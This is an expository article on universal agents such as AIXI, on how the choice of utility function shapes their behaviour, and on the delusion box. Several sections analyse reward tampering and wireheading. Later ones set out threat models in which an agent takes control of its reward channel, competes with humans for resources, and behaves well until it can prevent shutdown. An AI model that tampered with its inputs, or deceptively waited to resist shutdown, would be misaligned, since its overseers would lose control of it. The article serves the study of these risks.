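# Universal agents with different objectives: reward, knowledge, and utility over a learned model

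## What a universal agent is and where its objective enters

A universal agent is a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer program could simulate. It begins with no knowledge of its environment, only a preference for simple explanations, then revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and plans to maximize expected utility. The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which maximizes a reward signal. Its methods of learning and planning do not depend on reward, and since about 2011 researchers have combined them with other objectives. Some of the resulting agents seek knowledge, while others pursue states of the world that they have to infer from their observations.

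In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter built the first universal agent by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probability of each possible response from its environment. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts a sequence of symbols without that knowledge, by weighing every computable explanation of the symbols so far. Hutter replaced the true probabilities that decision theory needs with Solomonoff's predictions. The result was a theory of optimal behaviour in unknown environments, but the agent is uncomputable, as Hutter stated at the outset.

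### Actions, percepts and histories

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$ from its environment. A reward agent's percept consists of an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$; an agent with another objective may receive only the observation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for a predefined goal.

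The history, $h$, is the full record of actions and percepts so far. Most work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to what happens next. Universal agents don't assume this, so they have to keep the whole history. A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next percept.

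In this picture the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program well but a robot badly, because the robot's hardware is part of the world it acts on.

### Programs as hypotheses

An agent that does not know its environment needs a stock of hypotheses about it. Here every hypothesis is a program. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), use programs $q$ that read the agent's actions and print observations. A program is consistent with a history if, on reading the actions in that history, it prints exactly the observations in it. The prior $\rho$ gives each program a weight before any evidence arrives, and the weight of a history is the total weight of the programs consistent with it:

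$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q).$$

After history $h$ and action $a$, the agent predicts the next observation using the programs that have printed every observation so far correctly. The probability it gives to observation $o$, written $\rho(o \mid ha)$, is the share of these programs' total weight that belongs to those that print $o$ next. The agent learns by discarding each program that prints a wrong observation, which increases the remaining programs' shares.

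The universal prior gives a program of length $|q|$ bits the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects this rule with Epicurus's advice to discard no hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest one. Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Changing the machine lengthens a program by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, observe that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit but that it may matter in practice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites universal priors under which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

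A deterministic program cannot represent a coin toss by itself, but a collection of programs can. If half the surviving weight lies on programs that print "heads" next, the agent predicts heads with probability one half. Noisy environments therefore need no separate treatment, as Hutter (2012) points out. It is often more convenient, though, to let each hypothesis be an environment $\nu$ that may itself be random, and to average over those:

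$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of these probabilities over environments. With weights $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, the mixture is an equivalent definition of the universal prior, so $\xi$ denotes both. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

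Once hypotheses can be random, a surprising percept lowers a hypothesis's weight without necessarily removing it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), write Bayes' rule as an update to the weights after each percept:

$$w(\nu) \leftarrow w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)}.$$

An environment gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. For a deterministic program the numerator is 0 or 1, so the update again eliminates the programs that predicted a different percept.

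Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, and no algorithm can always tell them apart from the rest. The mixture over all programs is therefore only a semimeasure, which means that the values it gives to a string's one-symbol continuations may sum to less than the value of the string itself. In a probability measure, the two would be equal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the empty string has value 1 while "0" and "1" have value 1/4 each, so half of the total goes to no continuation. Some researchers interpret this kind of loss as the agent's chance of death.

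### The general agent of Ring and Orseau

What the agent should do with these predictions depends on what it values. Ring and Orseau wrote down an agent in which that is a free choice. Apart from the sets of possible actions and observations, three functions describe it completely: the prior $\rho$, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to every history, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$ that sets how much utility at a future step $k$ counts for an agent choosing at step $t$. (This $w$ is a different thing from the weights $w(\nu)$ on environments; the literature uses the letter for both.) After a history $h$ of length $|h|$, the agent sets $t = |h| + 1$ and takes the action

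$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\, v_t(ha),$$

where two equations define the values by referring to each other:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao),$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a}\, v_t(ha).$$

The value of an action is the average value of the histories that could result, weighted by the probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ that the agent assigns to each observation. The value of each resulting history is its utility, multiplied by the horizon weight for that step, plus the value of the best next action. Expanding these equations gives a tree that alternates between averaging over observations and maximizing over actions. Because $\rho(o \mid ha)$ depends on the history along each branch, the plan accounts for everything the agent would learn along the way.

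The function $u$ takes a history as its argument, not a state of the world. Two worlds that would give the agent the same actions and percepts therefore have the same utility, however much they differ in ways the agent can't perceive. If an agent is meant to care about something outside its percepts, its $u$ must somehow recover that thing from the history. Ring and Orseau give $u$ the range 0 to 1, but the utility function of their knowledge-seeking agent takes negative values, so the range is best read as a convention.

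The horizon function keeps the total finite. A common choice in their paper is $w(t,k) = 1$ when $k - t \le m$ and 0 beyond, so the agent plans over a window of $m+1$ steps. The window moves forward with the agent, so a reward just beyond it has weight 0 now and weight 1 at the next step. Leike instead gives each step $k$ a fixed discount $\gamma_k$, with a finite sum over all steps, so the weight on a given step doesn't change as the agent moves forward.

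If we replace $\rho$ with the true environment $\mu$ in the averaging equation, we get an informed agent with the same objective and nothing left to learn. Ring and Orseau use this agent as a benchmark. When the learning agent takes the same actions as the informed agent, its behaviour is optimal for its $u$ and $w$.

### AIXI as a special case

AIXI comes out of the template by filling two of the blanks. The prior is the universal prior, $\rho = \xi$, and the utility of a history is the latest reward in it, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$. Hutter (2012) writes the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and a universal machine $U$:

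$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}.$$

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given lifetime of percepts. The square brackets contain the total reward in that lifetime, and the objective appears nowhere else in the formula. The alternating maxima and sums are the planning tree. The formula omits the division that would turn weights into conditional probabilities, because dividing every action's value by the same number does not change which action's value is highest.

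According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in any single environment.

Leike proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although Hutter (2012) had described it that way. An agent is limit-computable if some program could print a series of guesses at the right action and eventually settle on it, even if no one could tell when it had settled. Agents that come within a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value are limit-computable. The margin helps because exact optimality can require determining which of two actions of almost equal value is better, while an agent with a margin may take either.

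Hutter (2012) reports that one practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. For questions about objectives, though, the uncomputable version is more useful. Ring and Orseau note that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. If such an agent does something its designer did not want, the likely cause is the objective, the prior or the setting, because the agent does not lack computing power.

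### A choice worked by hand

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent considers only two environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and the program for $\nu_1$ is one bit shorter than the program for $\nu_2$. The universal prior then gives $\nu_1$ twice the weight of $\nu_2$, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling to sum to one.

| | $\nu_1$ | $\nu_2$ |
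|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that A pays | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that B pays | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Take an agent that counts only the next reward ($m = 0$). Button A is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{7}{12}$, or about 0.58, and B is worth 0.5. The agent presses A. Say that it pays nothing. That outcome had probability 1/4 under $\nu_1$ and 3/4 under $\nu_2$, which makes 5/12 under the mixture, so the new weights are

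$$w(\nu_1) = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1/4}{5/12} = \frac{2}{5}, \qquad w(\nu_2) = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3/4}{5/12} = \frac{3}{5}.$$

After one failure, the agent considers the longer program more likely. The expected reward from A is now $\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.45$, while B's is still 0.5, so the agent switches to B. Since B gives a reward equally often in both environments, the agent learns nothing from pressing it and will keep pressing it forever.

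A longer horizon can change the choice. If the weights stay at 2/5 and 3/5 and the agent counts two rewards ($m = 1$), pressing A first has an expected immediate reward of 0.45. If A gives a reward, the weights return to 2/3 and 1/3 and the next press of A is worth 7/12. If not, the agent switches to B, which is worth 1/2. Starting with A is therefore worth $0.45 + 0.45\cdot\tfrac{7}{12} + 0.55\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.9875$, slightly less than the 1 expected from pressing B twice. If the agent counts three rewards ($m = 2$), starting with A is worth about 1.534 and starting with B is worth 1.5. The agent now accepts a lower expected reward on the next press because the result may help it choose later presses.

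The agent explores here without an added bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores only insofar as it expects the information to raise later reward. If A fails a second time, even the agent that considers three rewards switches to B permanently, whether or not A is the better button. This is a small example of AIXI's general failure to explore enough.

Suppose the earlier agent that counts one reward keeps its weights at 2/5 and 3/5, and only $u$ changes. A history now has utility 1 when the latest payout is 0, and utility 0 when it is 1. Button A is then worth 0.55 and B 0.5, so the agent presses A instead of B, even though its beliefs about the two buttons haven't changed.

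### Changing the objective alone

The same substitution works in the full agent. Aslanides and colleagues implemented several universal agents in one software framework and found that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-seeking one only in the utility function. Ring and Orseau likewise derive four agents from a single template. Two of the four also have their own horizon functions, so a difference in behaviour among the four is not necessarily due to $u$.

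Not every design lets the objective be swapped so easily. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent that has no model of the environment and directly predicts the return, the sum of future rewards, that will follow each action. Giving this agent a different goal would require changing the quantity it predicts. An agent built on Ring and Orseau's template predicts observations, and it can use those predictions with any $u$.

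According to Wyeth and Hutter, Orseau hints at a wide class of utility functions in a general setting but doesn't develop it rigorously, and "expected utility" is ambiguous for some of these functions when the mixture is only a semimeasure. For the most studied utility functions, the template is still definite enough to compare agents that have the same prior and planner but different $u$.

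## The delusion box and agents whose utility depends on their inputs

The utility function in Ring and Orseau's template scores histories, which record whatever inputs the agent received, accurate or not. An agent that can alter its own inputs can therefore raise its utility without doing anything its designer wanted. Ring and Orseau devised the delusion box as a test case for this and argued that agents with three different objectives would all use it.

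### An agent that writes its own observations

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a box that sits between this world and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives the result:

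$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent supplies the function. Each of its actions has two components,

$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle,$$

where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as a motor movement, that goes to the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, which changes nothing. For simplicity, the inner environment has no access to the program.

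Suppose an observation consists of a camera picture and a reward, and the inner environment sends ⟨corridor, 0.2⟩. With the identity function, the agent receives this observation unchanged. A program that sets the reward to 1 and leaves the picture alone delivers ⟨corridor, 1⟩, while a program that ignores its input might deliver ⟨beach, 1⟩ at every step. Both programs give full reward, but with the beach program the agent can no longer see where it is.

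The delusion box represents shortcuts that a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that dispenses its reward. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the intended task. The name recalls an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, who reported in 1954 that electrical stimulation of the septal area and other parts of the brain acted as positive reinforcement for rats. With an electrode in the right place, a rat would press a lever repeatedly just to receive the current. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* cites this experiment alongside Ring and Orseau's paper. *Delusion Box*, a reference page on the subject, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with arguing, before the box was proposed, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

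*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In the more familiar cases, the measurement works as designed but poorly reflects what the designer intended. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that turning in circles is optimal. A better reward function would fix that robot's behavior but would not help against a delusion box, which can overwrite the output of any reward function.

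### The reward agent

A reward agent that knew it had a delusion box would program it to output the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 covers an agent that is unsure whether it has a box. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the agent assigns to environments containing a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in those environments if it doesn't use the box. All values here are averages per step.

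If the agent uses the box, it gets 1 where the box exists and at least 0 where it doesn't, so

$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P(DB).$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar r$ where the box exists and at most 1 where it doesn't, so

$$v_{\text{no}} \le P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r).$$

Using the box is certainly better once the lower bound on $v_{\text{yes}}$ exceeds the upper bound on $v_{\text{no}}$. Rearranging gives

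$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time $P(DB)$ passes $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. At a probability of 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.65. An agent that already expects 0.9 has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. At $\bar r = 1$ the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so an agent that always gets full reward has no reason to use the box.

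The true threshold may be much lower, because both bounds rest on an assumption that favours honest work, namely that an agent without a box would get a perfect reward by working and none by trying to use the box. If honest work instead gives a reward of $\bar r$ whether or not the box exists, the agent compares $P(DB)$ with $\bar r$ directly, and the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.9.

The larger correction comes from letting the agent change its mind. Say that one attempt reveals whether the box exists, that a failed attempt costs one step's reward, and that the agent plans over $N$ steps. Trying the box is then worthwhile when

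$$\frac{P(DB)}{1 - P(DB)} > \frac{\bar r}{N(1 - \bar r)}.$$

With $N = 100$, the threshold is about 1% for the agent that expects 0.5 and about 8% for the agent that expects 0.9. A far-sighted agent will try the box even if it doubts that the box works, as long as it considers the possible gain worth risking one step's reward.

Having the agent verify its decisions against its own utility function would not stop it from using the delusion box, because using the box is an improvement by that function. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its own utility function. Ring and Orseau point out that this design would still leave the agent free to use the box.

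### The goal-seeking agent

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not avoid the problem, because the agent still has to recognize success from its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the utility function $u(h) = g(o_1, \ldots, o_{|h|})$, which is 1 at the step when the agent achieves its goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can achieve the goal only once, and its horizon function, $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, halves the value of success for each step of delay, so the agent prefers to finish quickly.

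The delusion box can produce any string of observations, including one that passes the test. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest string that would satisfy the test from now on, and let $l$ be the number of steps that the agent needs to bring about a passing string by acting in the inner environment. The fake can't take longer than the real thing, because the box could always print the same observations that the real plan would produce. So $|o^+| \le l$, and the two options compare as follows:

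$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge P(DB)\, 2^{-|o^+|}, \qquad v_{\text{no}} \le 2^{-l}.$$

The agent therefore uses the box once $P(DB) > 2^{|o^+| - l}$. This is Statement 2.

Suppose a robot's goal is a finished wall, which it recognizes from three consecutive pictures. If building the wall takes ten steps and printing the pictures takes three, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1%. The threshold rises to one half if building takes four steps, and to 1 if it takes three, in which case the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument.

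These thresholds are low largely because of the horizon function. An agent that discounted success by only 1% per step would have a threshold of $0.99^7$, or about 0.93, for the ten-step wall. It would still use a box that it was nearly sure of, since finishing sooner is better, but unlike the original agent, it would not take a chance on an unlikely one.

It also matters that $g$ depends only on observations. A history also contains the agent's actions, including the programs it sent to the box, so a utility function that took actions into account could assign no value to observations the agent had fabricated. But the designer would have to know in advance which parts of an action program a delusion box, and in a real environment anything that affects a sensor could serve as one.

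### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 for each correct prediction of its next input and 0 for each wrong one, regardless of what the input is. It predicts by Solomonoff induction, choosing the observation with the highest probability under $\rho$, and uses the same horizon function as the reward agent.

The best possible input for this agent is a constant. The agent chose the program in the box, so it can predict the program's output, and a constant string is about the easiest pattern for a predictor that favours short programs. A surprising world causes prediction errors, which the agent can avoid by using the box to block its observations of that world.

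Ring and Orseau argue for Statement 3 by counting the agent's prediction errors. With two possible observations, the agent always predicts the one favoured by most of the remaining weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. If the true environment starts with weight $2^{-1000}$, the remaining weight can be halved at most about 1,000 times, so the agent makes at most about 1,000 mistakes before it learns to predict that environment. For an environment $q$, the number is about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$. Suppose the true environment $q_b$ contains a box, and let $Q_B$ be the set of all environments that contain one. The set has more total weight than any of its members. If its weight is $2^{-30}$, Ring and Orseau reason, the agent needs only about 30 mistakes to become convinced that some box exists, long before it knows the details of the world behind the box. Once environments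 with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to print something predictable.

This is the least rigorous of the three derivations. A mistake also eliminates every environment in $Q_B$ that predicted wrongly, so the set's total weight shrinks as the agent learns. The count does not guarantee that the set will hold a majority after 30 mistakes, or before the agent has learned the true environment.

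The agent also has less to gain from the box than a reward agent, which gains $1 - \bar r$ from it at every step, forever. Because the environments in this setting are deterministic, the agent would make at most about 1,000 mistakes in its whole life if it ignored the box, so the box can prevent at most that many. For a world as complicated as ours, though, the number of avoidable mistakes would be enormous.

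### Seeing through the box

All three agents use the box, but the reward agent can still observe the world. Its observation has a reward part and an informational part, and it needs to overwrite only the reward. The other two have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent's behaviour with human drug use, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. They find the two blinded agents closer to humans in this respect.

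The prediction-seeking agent gains from blocking real observations for as long as it might fail to predict them. The goal-seeking agent needs only enough false observations to pass its test. After that it can gain no more utility, so it is indifferent among all actions, including observing the world again.

A blinded agent can't notice approaching danger, which matters once the environment can damage the agent. In the basic version of the delusion box, nothing can damage an agent, so neither the blinded agents nor the reward agent is at risk.

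Ring and Orseau argue that their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Its utility function is also defined on histories, so if they are right, not every such function fails in this way. The three agents that do fail all value certain inputs regardless of what caused them.

### What the arguments assume

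Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", and they say these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The inequalities for the reward agent and the goal-seeking agent are algebraically sound, but the claim that a learning agent will arrive at the beliefs the inequalities require is informal.

At the start the agent does not know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its environment and that $P(DB)$ is as high as the argument needs. They also expect each learning agent to converge to the behaviour of its informed counterpart, as they say AIXI does. That expectation is doubtful because, as *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) recounts, Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best achievable in the true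 environment. An agent that stops exploring too early might never discover a delusion box in its environment. Statement 1 is therefore conditional: a reward agent will use the box if it comes to believe strongly enough that the box exists.

The derivation also assumes that the box always delivers a reward of 1. If it delivers an average reward of $b$ instead, because it sometimes breaks down or someone sometimes switches it off, the same bounds give a threshold of $1/(1 + b - \bar r)$. With $b = 0.8$ and $\bar r = 0.5$ this is about 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a perfect box. With $b = 0.8$ and $\bar r = 0.9$ it is above 1, so the agent should keep working even if it is certain that the box exists. An agent therefore has reason to use an unreliable box only if its average reward without the box is below $b$. A sufficiently capable agent might try to make the box more reliable.

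The argument also depends on the template's definition of reward, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, which is the number the agent receives after any change by the box. If $u$ were instead the reward that the inner environment sent, the reward agent would gain nothing by using the box to change it. But the agent never sees the original reward once the box has overwritten it, so it would have to infer this utility from the history. Bill Hibbard's remedy starts from this problem and computes utility from a model of the environment that the agent has learned.

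*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, cites Ring and Orseau as showing that any reinforcement-learning agent will be vulnerable to the delusion box. This overstates their result by omitting the conditions on belief and reliability. One of the environments is a version of the box. An agent earns reward for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and it can water them one at a time by walking over them. It can also step into a bucket, which makes every plant look watered while the real plants stay dry. Since the reward depends on the agent's observation, standing in the bucket gives the highest observed reward.

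### A wireheading tile in AIXIjs

Aslanides built a working demonstration of the reward agent's dilemma in AIXIjs, a JavaScript collection of approximate universal agents that runs in a web browser. The agents move around a gridworld, a small maze of square tiles, looking for a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 at random intervals. For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets an agent modify its own sensors by stepping on it. From then on, every percept carries a reward equal to the largest integer that JavaScript can handle safely, about $10^{16}$.

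The agent was a Bayesian reward maximizer that planned six steps ahead. At first it explored the maze normally, searching for the dispenser. When the special tile came within six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the same enormous reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

The result confirms that the program does what the equations require and shows that the agent heads for the tile as soon as its plans can reach that far. Otherwise it adds little. Aslanides built in the tile and its effect, and the agent did not have to discover by accident what the tile did, so the demonstration supplies the belief that Ring and Orseau had to assume. The size of the reward also makes the outcome predictable. Even a one-in-ten-trillion chance of collecting it once would have an expected value of 1,000, more than the dispenser could give in six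 steps. Ring and Orseau's rewards stop at 1, so their agent has to weigh the probability of a box against the value of earning rewards without one. Aslanides calls wireheading almost by definition the most rational course for a reward maximizer and says that he designed the demonstration to illustrate this.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formally proves that an optimal agent will rewire its reward whenever it can, whatever it believes about its situation. The proof has the same limitation, because it assumes that the reward from rewiring exceeds every genuine reward, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption.

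### Why an agent might go looking

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* by explaining how an agent comes to suspect that it can control its reward. They consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message represents.

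Their central example assumes that the designer has a perfect measure of success, a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives this number as its reward. The agent has to work out how its actions affect its future rewards. At least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen, because the number on the display has so far always matched the number the camera sees. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the display, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. ("Distal" means far from the agent, and "proximal" means near it.)

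The agent can separate the hypotheses by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. As Cohen and Hutter described this test for The Decoder, the agent receives the number on the paper, learns that the distal hypothesis is false, and from then on tries to control what the camera sees. Because the reward does come through the camera, evidence can refute the distal hypothesis, which the designer hoped was true, but not the one that leads to wireheading.

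In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument and describes cases in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | A narrow system that performs one task without having to work out its goal |
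| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent designed to be pessimistic |
| It does not consider the proximal hypothesis far less plausible than the distal one | A chess program |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose rewards end before the door opens |
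| It can beat weaker opponents in any contest that is possible to win | None given; Cohen considers this one clear |

The earlier arithmetic for a one-step trial of the delusion box gives a rough estimate of how implausible the proximal hypothesis can be before the agent ignores it. For an agent that expects a reward of 0.9 per step and plans over a million steps, a test that forfeits one step's reward is worthwhile if the odds on the proximal hypothesis are better than about 9 in a million. Under the universal prior, the program for the proximal hypothesis can therefore be up to 16 bits longer than the program for the distal one before the test stops being worthwhile. Doubling the horizon allows one more bit.

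This explains why Cohen exempts chess. A chess program could consider the hypothesis that it is on Earth, inside a computer that simulates a game and awards points, and that someone could tamper with this computer. But this hypothesis takes far more than 16 extra bits to describe than the hypothesis that winning brings reward, and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test it. An agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so "what the camera sees" may take hardly more bits to describe than "what the display shows". Program lengths also depend on the universal machine, so the universal prior alone does not determine whether the assumption holds.

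An agent with the same reward objective could therefore behave quite differently if it had different beliefs. If it were certain of the distal hypothesis, it would maximize reward by trying to raise the number on the display, which in this example means making the world better. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen explains that the article leaves the meaning of "reward" open, so the agent starts out uncertain whether reward is what the supervisor hopes for or the physical signal.

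One interviewer proposed training the agent out of the wrong hypothesis by covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits both the old and new data. Enough of these exceptions might make the hypothesis so long that the agent would never consider it, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate that approach.

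Another approach changes how the agent decides but keeps the same objective and hypotheses. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter consider an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. Suppose wireheading is worth 1 if the reward is whatever someone types on a keyboard and 0.05 if the reward is the operators' satisfaction, while ordinary work is worth 0.8 in both cases. An ordinary Bayesian agent would try wireheading to find out which hypothesis is true. The pessimistic agent values wireheading at 0.05, so it keeps working. This works only if the agent considers the benign hypothesis plausible, and its caution also discourages it from trying other novel plans.

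### From testing to control

An agent that only experimented with the sheet of paper would be harmless, but the article warns that the agent would go further. It wants the camera to see a 1 at every future step, and people would probably interfere if they noticed that it had stopped doing its job. Cohen and Hutter add that asteroids and cosmic rays might also damage the camera. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so they expect a sufficiently powerful agent to compete with humans for all the energy it can get.

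*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a trained bear that does tricks for fish until it realizes that it can simply take the fish. An artificial agent that understood its situation equally well would also know that people could switch it off after discovering the theft, so it would have reason to wait until it had a workable plan to prevent a shutdown. Its good behaviour before then would not be evidence that it lacked the incentive to steal.

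This part of the argument requires much stronger assumptions than Ring and Orseau's Statement 1. An agent can use a delusion box in an otherwise empty world, but to dominate its surroundings it needs a long horizon, a rich set of actions and opponents it can defeat. Cohen accepts that an agent that planned only for the next hour would probably not try to dominate its surroundings, although he worries that it might instead break the clock that marks the end of the hour. Wyeth and Hutter cite the article as a reason to study other utility functions for AIXI, but they qualify its conclusion with "arguably".

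### Whether trained agents want reward

The agents discussed so far choose actions by calculating expected reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents produced by reinforcement learning usually don't work this way. In the methods he has in mind, reward adjusts the agent's internal workings so that the computations that led to it are more likely to recur. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the training strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about trash. If the robot later learns how the button works, pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and a robot that cares about trash has no reason to want that.

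Turner accepts the result for universal agents. He writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant. He objects that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximizer and, as far as he knows, is not the limit of any real training process. He later added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the environment.

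Cohen answers that a sufficiently general agent must learn its goal as it acts. An agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another can succeed only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. Any such observation passes through a physical channel that the agent might control. Cohen doubts that a system could maximize reward far better than any human without in some sense trying to.

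The two also disagree about evolution. Turner notes that natural selection long favoured reproductive success but produced humans who mostly pursue other things, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. Cohen considers evolution a slow optimizer that can select only among lives people have lived. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have shaped human motives. A reinforcement-learning algorithm with a model of the world could test its agent on new situations like this before they occurred, and correct it.

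Turner's argument is strongest for agents that learn habits and weakest for agents that search over plans and score them by predicted reward. Universal agents are the extreme case of this second kind, so the claims about the delusion box do not depend on whether Turner is right.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) suggests that an agent can end up with something like wireheading even if it isn't an optimal planner. In its experiment, trained agents earned reward for keeping their internal needs satisfied. They finished their episodes with those needs relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving the task was the optimal policy in every setting the researchers checked. A perfect planner with the same objective would therefore have solved the task. Ring and Orseau's reward agent, by contrast, uses the delusion box because it correctly calculates that doing so yields more reward.

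## Knowledge-seeking agents and three measures of knowledge

### An agent without a teacher

Besides tempting an agent to use the delusion box, reward requires someone to supply it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it needs a "teacher" to define its tasks by deciding what earns reward. The journal version (Orseau, 2014) adds that AIXI is therefore arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, and placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction only predicts and AIXI acts to obtain reward, while the knowledge-seeking agent acts to find out which predictions are right.

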